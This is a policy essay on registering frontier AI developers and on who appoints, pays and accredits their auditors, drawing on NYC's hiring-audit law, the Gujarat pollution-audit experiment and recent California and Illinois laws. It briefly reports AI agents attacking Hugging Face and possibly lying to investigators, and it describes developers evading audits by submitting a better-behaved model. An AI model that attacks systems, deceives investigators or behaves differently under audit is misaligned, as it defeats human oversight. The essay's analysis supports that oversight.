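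Foreign developers register when they want to sell in a country. Apple and Samsung filed their phone AI services in China in 2026, and the EU's AI Act applies to any company that puts a model on the EU market, wherever it is based. Making registration a condition of selling works well for the leading developers, which earn money in Europe and the United States. Governments have much less leverage over a foreign company that publishes its model weights for free, because blocking its sales would cost it little.

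### An audit duty without a list

New York City required audits without first finding out which employers needed them. Local Law 144, which the city began to enforce in July 2023, covers software that employers use to screen job applicants or decide on promotions. An employer must have an independent auditor test the tool for racial and sex bias every year. The employer must also post a summary of the results and notify candidates. The city did not set up a registry of tools or a central collection of audits.

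Each employer also decides for itself whether the law applies. The law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, weighs that output above every other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. Two employers using the same software can have different duties, depending on how they describe their decisions.

In *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright and colleagues tested the law five months after it took effect. They drew a random sample of 391 employers from a list based mostly on companies that had hired Cornell University graduates. In October and November 2023, 155 students searched the employers' websites and job listings as an applicant would, for up to 30 minutes per employer. The researchers then checked the students' findings and emailed the employers to ask what the search had missed.

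The researchers found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. Of the 267 employers with open jobs in the city, 14 (about 5%) had posted an audit. The sample leans toward professional jobs, so the figure may not hold for shops or warehouses. The bigger problem is that nobody can tell whether an employer without a posted audit is breaking the law, uses no such tool, or has decided that its tool doesn't count. The researchers call this uncertainty "null compliance". Of the 26 employers that answered their emails, 23 said that the law did not apply to them.

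The published audits also reported suspiciously good results. Auditors divide the rate at which a tool selects members of each group by the rate for the most-selected group, and a ratio below 0.8 is a common warning sign of discrimination. Only nine of the 386 ratios in the published reports fell below 0.8. Yet in a companion study, people in the auditing industry said that many tools on the market fail this test, and several auditors had clients who paid for an audit and then declined to publish it. These auditors knew of employers that were probably breaking the law, but they did not have to tell the city because the law places duties only on employers. If the law had required auditors to report each engagement, the city would have had a partial list of employers to check.

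Later researchers did find more. Metaxa (2025) and co-authors collected 116 public audits up to November 2024, but described great difficulty in locating them.

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, the state's chief auditor, published a review of New York City's enforcement of its AI hiring law from July 2023 through June 2025. The Comptroller called the system ineffective, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which enforces the law, relied mainly on complaints, but 75% of the test calls the Comptroller's staff made to the city's 311 hotline never reached the department. One caller was told to complain to the employer that was supposedly breaking the law, according to Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*,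 a post for a consultancy that advises employers on such audits.

The department had also reviewed 32 companies itself and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same 32 and found at least 17 potential violations. The department took the 32 names from published research on employers that had already posted audits, so even a perfect review would have missed the worst offenders, the employers that had posted nothing.

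Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga had told the city council that the department was struggling because it had no expertise in AI or discrimination, had received no new resources for the law and had heard few complaints (Mayuga, 2025, *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga*). Wright and colleagues write that the law gives the department no authority to investigate on its own initiative, while the Comptroller concluded that it could do so but rarely did.

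The department accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full, but it declined to set up a process for finding violations without relying on complaints. It said it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance. That is a weak defense, because it had looked only at employers with published audits. It has since gained the means to look further. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This In New York City* (2026) reports that the mayor plans to add 71 positions to the department's staff of 450, and that a new division of 36 data scientists, technologists and economists will help it build cases.

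### What a registry can verify

A registry records which companies registered, when, and what they declared. It makes concealment riskier, because a developer that fails to register when required has broken the law even if no one has examined its model. But to check whether the declarations are true and the list is complete, officials need information from someone other than the companies.

Several sources could help officials find the companies and models to be checked. Chip sellers and cloud companies know who has enough computing power to train a frontier model, app stores know which services are on sale, and auditors know who their clients are. California's new registry lists auditors, so the state could ask each of them for its clients and compare the names with its list of developers. The EU's rule on claimed exemptions would also work well elsewhere. For example, a developer could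 have to declare every model above a tenth of the threshold and show the calculation for any model it claims is below the threshold. Officials could then check the calculation, whereas New York City could only guess why an employer had disclosed nothing.

Without such checks, companies can learn to meet a registry's filing requirements without complying in practice. In 2026 Chinese police inspected registered models and services across the country and found problems with the sourcing, labeling or use of training data at more than 60% of the companies, according to Global Times' *Chinese police find AI training data problems at over 60% of firms*. More than 200 services had not carried out the cybersecurity protection that the law requires. Most operators had concentrated on preventing inappropriate answers, which the filing tests measure, and lacked verifiable controls over their data. Suppliers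 to one leading developer vetted and trained its data labelers without its knowledge. Some companies' written policies did not match what they did.

*Global Times* is a state-run newspaper, and its report does not explain how the police chose the companies. If they chose companies they already suspected, the 60% figure overstates how common the problems are. But these were registered services, so the filing process either missed the faults or did not check for them.

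Officials can also mistake a longer list for a more complete one. New York City relies on its agencies to report which AI tools they use. When a state audit criticized this reliance, a spokesperson pointed to the record number of tools in the city's latest annual report (Route Fifty's *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC's AI governance* (2026)). The number could have risen because agencies reported more honestly or because they bought more software.

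A list of frontier AI developers and models would be short. Six developers with four new or upgraded models a year each would produce 24 entries. By comparison, Chinese offices processed 357 filings and registrations in September and October 2026 alone. A few officials could read every entry on the frontier list, redo the compute calculation from the company's logs and choose some of the models for inspection.

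## Choosing who appoints and pays the auditor

In most industries, the audited company chooses and pays its auditor. This saves public money, but it gives the auditor a reason to keep the company happy. The damage is hard to measure because a false pass looks like a true one until somebody repeats the audit. In the Indian state of Gujarat, researchers changed who appointed and paid the auditors at half of a group of factories, and then repeated audits.

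### The Gujarat experiment

Gujarat's High Court created the state's environmental audit system in 1996 because government inspections seemed to be failing. An audit firm visited each plant for about a day in each of three seasons, measured its air and water pollution, and reported to the plant and the state regulator. The system had many of the safeguards that lawmakers now propose for AI auditors. The regulator certified every audit team, recertified it every two years and required its members to have relevant degrees. No firm could audit a plant more than three years in a row, and a firm that filed false reports could lose its certification. But each plant chose its own auditor and paid a fee the two had agreed on.

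*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports that regulators, auditors and plants all thought the audit results were unreliable. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees ($480) on average, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind in the study, cost about 40,000, so some auditors were evidently writing down readings they had never taken. An auditor who takes the measurements cannot match the price of one who skips them. An earlier draft of the study (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2012) adds that many of the best-regarded auditors had cut back or closed their audit business to work as consultants.

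In 2009 the researchers and the regulator randomly put about half of the 473 eligible plants around Ahmedabad and Surat under new rules for two years. The researchers randomly assigned an auditor to each plant in this group, and a central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a modest profit. Engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year pay depended on accuracy, with the most accurate half of the auditors getting 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000. The other plants went on hiring their own auditors.

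Near the end, the colleges also made unannounced back-checks at a sample of those other plants. The difference was clear in the readings for particulates (soot and dust from a plant's boiler).

| | Plants that hired their own auditor | Plants with an assigned auditor |
|---|---|---|
| Auditors' particulate readings between 75% and 100% of the legal limit | 73% | 39% |
| Back-check readings in the same range | 19% | 14% |
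| False passes, all pollutants | 29% | about 5% |

The back-checks found 59% of the plants that hired their own auditors over the particulate limit, where the auditors had found 7%. If the auditors' readings had clustered just under the limit because plants cleaned up only as far as the law demanded, or because officials had set the limit at a level that most plants already met, the back-checks would have clustered there too. The auditors also reported too few very clean plants. Duflo and colleagues suggest that it was cheaper to write down a number just inside the limit than to measure a low one properly.

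The new rules cut false passes by about 80%. Audit firms that worked under both sets of rules at once reported more truthfully at the plants assigned to them, so the improvement did not depend on finding more honest firms. Some false reporting remained, and assigned auditors still reported far more particulate readings just under the limit than the back-checks found.

Pollution also fell by an average of 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how widely the readings vary), according to a separate survey about six months after the last audits. The reduction was clear for water pollution but not for air. It came from the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the legal limit barely changed. The regulator mostly reserved its harshest penalties, such as cutting off a plant's electricity, for extreme violations, so the worst polluters had the most to fear from an honest report. Part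 of the average fall came from a few very dirty plants in the comparison group, and the estimate shrank to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations when the researchers capped the most extreme readings.

The researchers estimate the cost at around $1,300 per plant, including back-checks, extra auditing and new pollution equipment, and the benefit at $7,300. They call these numbers far from definitive, and the benefit in particular depends on uncertain estimates of the harm pollution does.

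### Why nobody knows which part worked

Every plant under the new rules got all the changes at once, so the experiment cannot show how much random assignment, the central fund, the back-checks or the accuracy pay each contributed. The 473 plants were too few to test each part separately. The researchers also doubted that some parts would work alone. Without back-checks, an auditor can pocket a higher fee or hand it back to the plant. Back-checks help less if plants can still reward a lenient auditor with more work. Random assignment helps little if the fee doesn't cover the cost of an honest audit.

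Two pieces of evidence, neither from random variation, suggest that checking auditors and paying them for accuracy matter in their own right. Reported pollution at the plants with assigned auditors had been drifting down, then jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations at the start of the second year, when accuracy pay began. Among plants that hired their own auditors, audit firms that had recently been back-checked reported more accurately. A legislature that copied only the random assignment should therefore not expect an 80% improvement.

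The package also had no statistically detectable effect on missing audits. Roughly three plants in ten filed no report each year. A reform of this kind makes reports more truthful, but it has to be combined with a registry to make sure that plants file them.

### Competition and payment in other markets

No comparable experiment exists for most industries, but two large observational studies had similar findings. *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) analyzed 28 million vehicle emissions tests at more than 11,000 private testing stations in New York State. The state restricted what stations could charge, so they could not attract customers with lower prices, but they could attract them by passing their cars. Stations with more local rivals passed cars at considerably higher rates, and were also more likely to lose a customer whose car they failed. Busy districts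 may differ from quiet ones in ways the data don't capture, but the loss of these customers is what one would expect if people choose stations that are likely to pass their cars.

*Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (Short, Toffel and Hugill, 2016) examines nearly 17,000 audits of working conditions at factories that supply international companies. Auditors reported fewer violations when the factory paid for the audit than when the buyer did. They also reported fewer at factories they had personally visited before. Factories whose buyers pay may differ from the rest, so the study can't prove that payment caused the gap. Still, the buyer needs to know about problems that the factory usually hopes to keep hidden.

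Credit ratings offer a similar comparison, since most companies that issue bonds pay for their own ratings, but some agencies charge investors instead. Duflo and colleagues cite a 2011 study by Strobl and Xia, which compared the ratings that one agency of each type gave the same companies. The ratings differed more where the agency paid by issuers seemed to have more business at stake. That agency had the same reputation to protect in every case, so reputation alone did not keep its ratings consistent.

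### The auditor's inequality

In each of these markets an auditor who finds a failure weighs the client's future business against the risk of punishment for hiding it. An auditor who cares only about money reports the failure only if:

chance of losing the client × future profit from the client < chance of being caught × penalty for a false pass

Suppose an AI auditor expects $10 million in future profit from a developer, and a bad report carries a 50% risk of losing that client. Reporting the failure then costs the auditor $5 million on average. If the regulator catches 5% of false passes, the two sides are equal when the penalty is $100 million:

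0.5 × $10 million = 0.05 × $100 million = $5 million

The penalty therefore has to exceed $100 million before honesty pays.

Few specialist auditors could pay that. For most of them, the worst penalty is losing their license, which is worth only the profit it would have brought. If an auditor expects $30 million in profit from all its clients together, the threat of losing its license deters false passes only if the regulator catches more than one in six. A big accounting firm has much more to lose, which is the usual argument for relying on reputation as a safeguard. But the partner in charge of a client may have built a career on that one account, so a false pass may be worth the risk to the partner even when it isn't to the firm.

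Regulators can raise the auditor's expected penalty by checking more often. At a 20% chance of detection, the required penalty falls from $100 million to $25 million. Random assignment instead reduces what the auditor expects to lose by giving an unfavorable report. If the developer cannot dismiss the auditor or influence the next assignment, the auditor has no chance of losing the client because of an unfavorable report. The expected loss is then zero, and even a small penalty outweighs it.

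Random assignment does not remove an auditor's temptation to save money by doing less work, which the inequality leaves out. If an auditor can save $1 million by skipping half the tests, and 5% of such shortcuts are caught, the penalty must exceed $20 million to deter this. This is why the Gujarat researchers combined assignment with back-checks and a fee that covered the work. Bribes and side contracts can also undermine assignment. An assigned auditor that also sells consulting to the developer still risks losing that business if it reports problems.

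### Illinois lets the developer choose

In every audit market that Duflo and colleagues knew of in 2013, the audited party hired the auditor directly. Illinois's SB 315, the first state law to require independent audits of frontier developers, follows the same practice. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) sets out its terms. Each large developer must hire an independent third party to audit it every year, starting on January 1, 2028, or 90 days after it first qualifies as a large developer, whichever is later. The auditor checks whether the developer complies with the act and assesses the internal controls meant to keep it compliant. The auditor must follow generally accepted auditing standards and have technical expertise in frontier model safety.

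The audit report must describe whether the developer has "substantially complied", explain each deviation and recommend improvements. Within 30 days of receiving it, the developer must publish a redacted copy with a summary and send the report to the state's emergency management agency and the attorney general. The developer must keep the report for the life of the model plus five years. A developer that doesn't have the audit done, or doesn't publish it, can be fined.

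Requiring publication improves on New York City's hiring law, under which some employers paid for an audit and then kept it to themselves. But the duty to publish begins only when the developer receives the report. A developer that learns in conversation that the findings will be bad could end the contract and hire another auditor, and Levi and colleagues describe nothing in the act to prevent this. Illinois could close much of this gap with little added burden by requiring auditors to tell the state when an engagement starts and why it ends. American public companies already have to disclose a change of auditor, along with any recent disagreements over the accounts.

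Price is another worry, since a developer that buys an audit only to comply with the law has little reason to pay for a thorough one. Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Center for Democracy and Technology similarly says in Jefferson Public Radio's *'Evaluators' are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* that organizations tend to do the minimum when an assessment exists to meet a legal requirement. In Gujarat, firms could meet the requirement with an audit that cost less than taking the measurements.

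Leniency would also be harder to detect in Illinois than it was in Gujarat. The Indian researchers had thousands of readings and a numerical limit, so invented results clustered visibly just below it. Illinois will get about six reports a year, each giving an opinion on whether a company has "substantially" complied. A lenient auditor can call a serious lapse a minor deviation, and six reports are far too few to show a pattern. The rules about who hires the auditor matter more if statistics cannot expose this leniency.

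### Access as a form of payment

An evaluator may not be independent of a lab even if the lab pays it nothing. Many of the organizations that test frontier models are nonprofits, such as METR, which measures what AI systems can do and reviews companies' risk assessments. In October 2026, Rif Saurous of METR told a California Senate hearing that auditors are under "soft pressure" to maintain good relationships with the labs so that the labs will keep working with them, according to the news organization CalMatters. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who wrote California's law on a registry of AI auditors, has heard the same worry from evaluators, which she described to Jefferson Public Radio as "We have to be careful, because we want them to let us back in."

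For a donor-funded evaluator, access replaces profit in the inequality. Without access to unreleased models, it has little to publish and less to offer its donors, and each developer decides alone which evaluators get access. If one of six developers refuses, the evaluator loses a sixth of the developers whose models it could evaluate.

Free resources create a similar dependence. In the summer of 2026, METR investigated OpenAI agents that had attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI provided the inquiry with about $400,000 worth of free computing credits, according to The Next Web's *California is deciding who may verify AI* (2026). METR used an OpenAI model to read more than 70,000 messages, and a version of that model had taken part in the attack. The investigators could not rule out that the model had lied to them. This does not show that METR softened its findings,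 and its openness about the problem counts in its favor. But the inquiry could hardly have run on that scale if OpenAI had refused the credits, and an investigator should not have to ask the company under investigation for them.

In September 2026, Anthropic named the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, reports that each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years, and that Accenture was already the largest user of Anthropic's programming tool, Claude Code. For now, Anthropic will pay for the evaluation directly, although it said in the same announcement that the money ought to come from pooled or government sources, which do not exist yet.

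A month later, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) said that evaluators should not hold equity in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally. Accenture is large enough to survive losing Anthropic, so it may well pass that test. But the inequality depends on how much Accenture would lose by publishing a damaging report. A firm with a five-year partnership and thousands of staff who rely on the client's product could lose a lot. Assigning the audit at random would not remove that stake, so a law that assigns auditors also needs to exclude firms with substantial other business with the developer.

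### Assigning auditors in California

The California government's November 2026 report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, recommends that the state license auditors and consider having officials assign evaluations to them, instead of leaving AI companies to hire their own, according to CalMatters. The licensed auditors would also have to give state regulators their unredacted findings, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*.

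Gillian Hadfield was one of the four outside experts who advised on the report, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). Hadfield also co-wrote the proposal for regulatory markets, in which AI companies would choose among competing private regulators. The two ideas are hard to reconcile. The New York emissions tests suggest that examiners become more lenient when they compete for clients who can choose between them. Auditors could avoid that problem by competing for a place on the state's list, with officials or a lottery assigning them to companies.

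An official who appoints the auditor can match the auditor's skills to the developer's problems. But auditors will then want to please the official, who may have a political reason to be harsh with one company and lenient with another. Drawing the auditor at random from a published list removes both the developer's influence and the official's, though it will occasionally produce a poor match. A draw among auditors who all meet the standard for the job seems safer for an industry with few companies and strong political connections.

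Poorly designed details can undermine either method. Developers will want a right to object to an auditor, but they should have it only where there is a genuine conflict of interest, such as when the auditor also works for a rival. A developer that can strike two names from a list of three for any reason effectively chooses its own auditor.

An auditor may need months to learn how a frontier developer trains and tests its models, so drawing a new auditor every year would waste much of that work. Duflo and colleagues suggested terms longer than a year where auditors must learn a complex client's operations. With six developers and fixed three-year terms, the state could stagger the draws so that two developers change auditor each year. The developer should not be able to end the term early, and the auditor should not be eligible for a second consecutive term. Familiarity is still a risk, since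 the factory auditors who returned to the same site reported fewer violations, so individual staff might have to rotate sooner than the firm.

### Other ways to pay

Appointment and payment are separate decisions. A state could assign the auditor and still bill the developer. If the developer had to pay a fixed fee whatever the findings, most of the incentive problem would be gone. The remaining problem is payment for extra work. An auditor who finds something alarming partway through may need more money to investigate it, and the developer would have to approve it.

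A pooled levy, in which every developer pays into a fund that pays the auditors, deals with this better. Caroline Siegel-Singh of the Federation of American Scientists, a think tank, told Jefferson Public Radio that companies and governments should pool money this way to avoid repeating the experience of the bond-rating business before the 2008 financial crisis. Of the complex mortgage-backed securities that Standard & Poor's first rated AAA between 2005 and 2007, 80% had fallen below investment grade by mid-2009, according to International Monetary Fund figures cited by Duflo and colleagues.

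Illinois's emergency management agency may already charge large developers pro rata fees to cover the cost of administering SB 315, as New York's office may under the RAISE Act. Extending those charges to cover auditors' fees would be a modest legal change. The fund should also buy computing power, because an evaluator on a state salary still depends partly on the developer if the developer provides free credits. California's report instead proposes a surcharge on the fees that AI companies pay to auditors, to finance a public computing service called CalCompute. CalCompute may be worth funding, but taxing audits makes thorough ones more expensive, whereas a charge based on revenue or training compute would not.

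A levy is still vulnerable to whoever controls the fund. A legislature can withhold money from it, and developers can lobby for a lower rate. Setting the rate in statute for several years at a time and keeping the money out of the general budget would help with both problems.

Insurers are an attractive choice to appoint and pay auditors because they lose money when an auditor misses something. UL, which tests electrical goods, began in the 1890s as a laboratory funded by fire insurers. Fires were common enough for insurers to learn from claims which products were dangerous, and most were small enough for insurers to cover. Neither is true of a catastrophe caused by AI. If an insurer covers a developer for up to $500 million and puts the yearly risk of a full payout at one in a thousand, its expected loss is $500,000 a year. It would not sensibly spend more than that on an annual audit, though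 the harm to the public could be many times the policy limit. Insurers could usefully pay for checks on more ordinary failures, such as data breaches, where they have claims to learn from.

Charities already fund part of the field. Auditors they fund don't have to worry about losing a developer's fee, and can do research that no developer would commission. But charitable funding does not secure access to developers' systems, and donors can change their minds or have investments in AI companies themselves. It is also a poor basis for a legal duty, because the government would be requiring audits that happen only if donors choose to fund them. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) quotes Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, as saying that evaluators need "a viable business model". Philanthropy is better suited to funding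 second opinions in addition to the required audit.

### Too few qualified auditors

The most serious practical objection to assigning auditors is that few organizations can do the work. CNBC describes a handful of small groups, including METR, Apollo Research and Transluce. If only three organizations can competently test a frontier model for dangerous abilities, assigning them at random offers little variety. It may also send the group that specializes in testing for deception to a developer whose main risk is cyberattacks.

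The shortage of auditors limits every arrangement, though. Illinois will need about six audits a year, and three organizations must do them, whether developers or officials choose the auditors. The shortage may even make company-hired auditors a little more honest, since a developer with few alternatives cannot easily punish a strict auditor. Duflo and colleagues accept that concentrated audit markets can give better incentives, but add that recent American history shows concentration is not enough by itself. As more auditors enter the market, developers will have more alternatives, and the risk that they shop for a lenient auditor will grow. A random draw will also have become practical by then, so a state could write assignment into law now and phase it in as its list of auditors grows.

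A fair and certain fee should also help the list grow. When the Gujarat researchers offered work at a price that covered the cost, auditors volunteered for more plants than the study had available. The list of AI evaluators would grow more slowly, because the Gujarat firms were already certified and an AI evaluator needs years of training. However, there are more individual experts than organizations. The European Union appointed 60 independent experts to a scientific panel in June 2026, according to The Next Web, and the panel can alert the European Commission when a general-purpose model poses a concrete risk. Panel members advise and do not run audits, but a state could hire people like them to fill skill gaps on assigned audit teams.

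Splitting the audit by type of work would help sooner. Many firms can check governance records or computer security, so a state could assign that work by lottery almost at once. Few groups are qualified to test for dangerous abilities, so the state could appoint one directly or use government testers until enough groups qualify to make a lottery worthwhile.

In a September 2026 letter, more than 200 AI researchers and evaluators offered another partial remedy. They urged developers to admit several evaluation groups, give each as much access as the company's own safety staff, and rely on evaluators who keep full editorial control and disclose conflicts of interest. In the inequality, a second group raises the chance that a false pass is caught, because its findings may contradict the first group's report. But if both groups depend on the same developer's goodwill, each will have the same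 reason to stay quiet.

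## Licensing auditors and checking their work

Whether a developer hires its own auditor or a state assigns one by lot, an accreditor first has to decide which organizations are fit to do the work. Accreditors examine an auditor's staff, finances and methods, but they rarely recheck whether the companies it passed deserved to pass.

### What an accreditor examines

Private accreditation bodies, such as the ANSI National Accreditation Board in the United States and UKAS in Britain, do much of this work. An assessor reads the auditor's procedures, checks its staff's training, looks for conflicts of interest in its ownership and other business, and reviews a sample of past audit files. The assessor usually also watches the staff conduct a real audit. This screens out incompetent organizations. But people work more carefully when an assessor is watching, and a file can look complete when its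 findings are wrong.

ISO/IEC 17025, the international standard for testing laboratories, requires them to compare their results with those of other laboratories. Usually an organizer sends the same sample to many laboratories, so one with a faulty meter soon stands out. ISO/IEC 17021-1, the standard for organizations that certify how companies are managed, has no such test, because there is no way to give many certifiers identical companies to assess.

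AI auditing has so far followed the certifiers' approach. ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, describes an AI management system, which is the set of policies, responsibilities, risk assessments and internal reviews a company uses to run its AI work. ISO/IEC 42006, published in 2025, adds requirements for the organizations that certify companies against that standard, such as what their auditors must know about AI and how long an audit should take. Anthropic has held an ISO 42001 certificate since January 2025, which means that an accredited certifier found the required processes in place. The standard sets no limit on a model's abilities, and a certifier can award the certificate without testing the model for dangerous ones.

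### French breast implants

Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a manufacturer in the south of France, sold silicone breast implants to as many as 400,000 women around the world. The German company TÜV Rheinland, its notified body, had approved PIP's quality system in 1997. For years PIP filled most of its implants with cheap industrial silicone instead of the medical gel described in its paperwork.

TÜV Rheinland visited PIP eight times between 1998 and 2008 and announced its visits in advance, so PIP's staff had time to hide the evidence. It never tested the implants or examined the business records, which might have shown that PIP was buying too little medical gel. French officials uncovered the fraud in March 2010, when they inspected the factory after surgeons reported an unusual number of ruptures.

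In 2017 the Court of Justice of the European Union held that a notified body had no general duty to make surprise visits, test devices or read business records. It had to act only when evidence suggested that a device might break the rules. An accreditor could therefore have examined TÜV Rheinland's competence, independence and procedures and found nothing wrong. But in 2021 an appeals court in Paris found the company negligent.

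In 2000, the US Food and Drug Administration inspected PIP because it was selling saline implants in the United States, and cited it for poor manufacturing practices. The inspectors were looking at a different product and did not discover the silicone fraud, but the faults they found were in the company's quality control, which TÜV Rheinland had certified.

The European Union tightened its rules twice. From 2013, teams from the European Commission and other member states joined national authorities in assessing notified bodies, and the Commission urged notified bodies to visit manufacturers unannounced. The Medical Device Regulation, which has applied since 2021, requires them to audit manufacturers unannounced at least once every five years and to test samples of their products. Some notified bodies dropped out, and manufacturers had to wait for those that remained.

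PIP showed its auditor documents for one product and sold another. An AI developer could do the same by giving the auditor a better-behaved model than the one its customers or engineers use. An auditor can guard against this by computing a digital fingerprint of the weights it tested and comparing it, in unannounced checks, with the fingerprint of the weights on the company's servers.

### Company accounts

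Before 2002, American accounting firms that audited public companies checked each other's work through peer review. A reviewing firm had reason to be lenient, since other firms would soon review it. Deloitte gave Arthur Andersen a clean review about a month after Enron, one of Andersen's largest clients, filed for bankruptcy in December 2001. Enron had paid Andersen about $52 million in 2000, more than half of it for work other than the audit.

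Congress responded with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB). The board registers audit firms, writes auditing standards and can fine firms or bar them from auditing public companies. It inspects firms that audit more than 100 public companies every year, and most others at least once every three years. Its inspectors choose particular audits, read the working papers, question the auditors and decide whether the evidence was enough to support the auditor's opinion.

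In 2023 the inspectors judged that auditors had lacked sufficient evidence in 46% of the audits they examined, and in 2024 the figure was 39%. At the four largest firms the rate fell from 26% to 20%. These rates probably overstate how common bad audits are, because the inspectors select many of the audits for their risk. An audit with too little evidence can also still reach the right conclusion, so the figures do not measure how many passes were wrong. Still, these were registered firms with qualified staff and written procedures, and an accreditor who checked only the staff and procedures would have missed the weak audits.

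Inspection also seems to change how auditors behave. *Does PCAOB Inspection Access Improve Audit Quality?* (Lamoreaux, 2016) compared foreign auditors of companies listed in the United States, some in countries that let the board inspect them and some in countries that refused. Auditors the board could inspect were more likely to warn that a client might fail and to report weaknesses in its controls. The countries differed in other ways too, but few studies in this field come closer to an experiment.

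In 2025 the House of Representatives voted to abolish the board and move its duties to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), but the provision was dropped from the budget bill in the Senate. The board's chair then resigned in July at the request of the SEC, which appoints the board's members.

### Hospitals

American hospitals offer the most direct comparison of private auditors with government inspectors. To be paid by Medicare, the federal insurance program for older people, a hospital must show that it meets federal conditions on safety and care. It can either pay a private accreditor, usually the Joint Commission, to inspect it or have state officials do so.

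*Association between patient outcomes and accreditation in US hospitals* (Lam, Figueroa and colleagues, 2018) compared 3,337 accredited hospitals with 1,063 that state officials had reviewed. The study followed more than four million Medicare patients admitted between 2014 and 2017.

| | Accredited privately | Reviewed by the state |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths within 30 days, medical patients | 10.2% | 10.6% |
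| Deaths within 30 days, surgical patients | 2.4% | 2.4% |
| Readmissions within 30 days, medical patients | 22.4% | 23.2% |
| Readmissions within 30 days, surgical patients | 15.9% | 15.6% |
| Patients' overall rating, out of five stars | 3.2 | 3.4 |

Only the differences in medical readmissions and patient ratings were statistically significant, and they favor different kinds of examiner. Accredited hospitals also tend to be larger and more urban. Lam and colleagues adjusted for such differences, but a study of this kind cannot rule out that some remained. The study gives little reason to think that either kind of examiner keeps patients much safer than the other.

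Yet state officials and accreditors often disagree about the same hospital. Medicare has state officials repeat a sample of the accreditors' surveys within 60 days. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO) examined 500 of these repeat surveys from 2000 to 2002 in *CMS Needs Additional Authority to Adequately Oversee Patient Safety in Hospitals* (2004). State officials found serious deficiencies at 157 of the hospitals, and the Joint Commission had missed them at 123 of those.

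An accreditor's error rate depends on the denominator. The Joint Commission failed to spot 123 of 157 deficient hospitals, or 78%. Medicare instead divides the misses by all 500 hospitals in the sample, which gives 25%. Where few hospitals are deficient, an accreditor could pass every hospital without looking and still score well on Medicare's measure. A regulator of AI auditors should publish the first kind of figure, since the public needs to know how often an auditor misses a real problem.

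Accreditors miss many deficiencies, yet patients do about as well, so perhaps the missed deficiencies matter less than the label "serious" suggests. Many concerned the building, including fire safety, which seldom affects whether a patient survives pneumonia. An accurate audit is useful only to the extent that meeting the standard reduces harm, and nobody has measured that for frontier AI.

### A gasoline-powered alarm clock

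Energy Star is the American government's label for products that use little energy. In 2009 and 2010, GAO investigators used fictitious companies to apply for the label for 20 invented products. GAO's *Covert Testing Shows the Energy Star Program Certification Process Is Vulnerable to Fraud and Abuse* (2010) reports that the program approved 15 and rejected only two. The approved products included a gasoline-powered alarm clock and an "air cleaner" whose picture showed a space heater with a feather duster and strips of flypaper stuck to it.

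For most categories, officials accepted the manufacturer's own figures, so nobody had tested the products. From 2011 the Environmental Protection Agency required manufacturers to have products tested in a recognized laboratory and approved by a certification body before using the label. Certification bodies also had to retest some approved products every year.

Accreditation was an improvement here because a laboratory needs a physical product to test, and the investigators had none. It helps most where there was no outside check before, which is roughly the starting point for much of AI auditing. The case also shows that a government can test a certification system cheaply. In nine months, a few investigators with invented companies learned more about Energy Star than they could have by reading its procedures.

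### California's auditors

On September 9, 2026, California Governor Gavin Newsom signed the first two American laws on who may audit AI. AB 1405 creates a mandatory registry of auditors, and SB 813 creates a voluntary designation for better-qualified auditors. Neither law requires AI companies to be audited.

AB 1405 applies to "covered" audits, which assess the controls a company needs to comply with state law, so tests that only measure what a model can do may fall outside it. According to the law firm's summary on Mondaq, an auditor has to give the state its contact details, qualifications and standard operating procedure, pay a fee, and keep its reports and supporting documents for at least ten years. Each audit report must explain the scope, results and limitations, and whether the company followed its internal safety standards.

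The independence rules have a gap because they let an auditor join a company days after signing a favorable report on it. Auditors may not take on an audit if a financial or other interest would reasonably be expected to impair their objectivity, and they may not evaluate their own earlier work. They also may not assign someone who was responsible for the subject of the audit at the company in the past 12 months. CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) reproduces an earlier draft of the bill that barred auditors from taking a job with the company for 12 months after the audit. The enacted law bars them from seeking or accepting one only while they are working on the audit.

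The registry will also accept complaints from the public. The Government Operations Agency, which runs it, can investigate, remove an auditor and refer the case to the attorney general. Accountants in good standing with the state's Board of Accountancy are exempt from some of the reporting and independence rules, and the board investigates complaints against them. This avoids duplicate rules, but it puts the board in charge of judging audits of AI systems, which are very different from its usual work.

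Under the text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), applicants to become designated auditors (IVOs) submit their qualifications and the benchmarks and methods they propose to use. The agency must consider their technical expertise, how they handle conflicts of interest and their independence from the companies they assess. An IVO may charge market rates but may not accept payment that depends on the result. The agency must also decide when to suspend an IVO, considering misrepresentations, poor documentation, conflicts of interest and cybersecurity lapses.

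These criteria all concern how an auditor works. Each year an IVO reports to the agency and the legislature on its methods, governance and funding, but the law does not require the report to include its findings about companies, or require the agency to repeat any audits. The agency would learn of misconduct mostly through complaints, the method that failed in New York City's enforcement of its hiring law.

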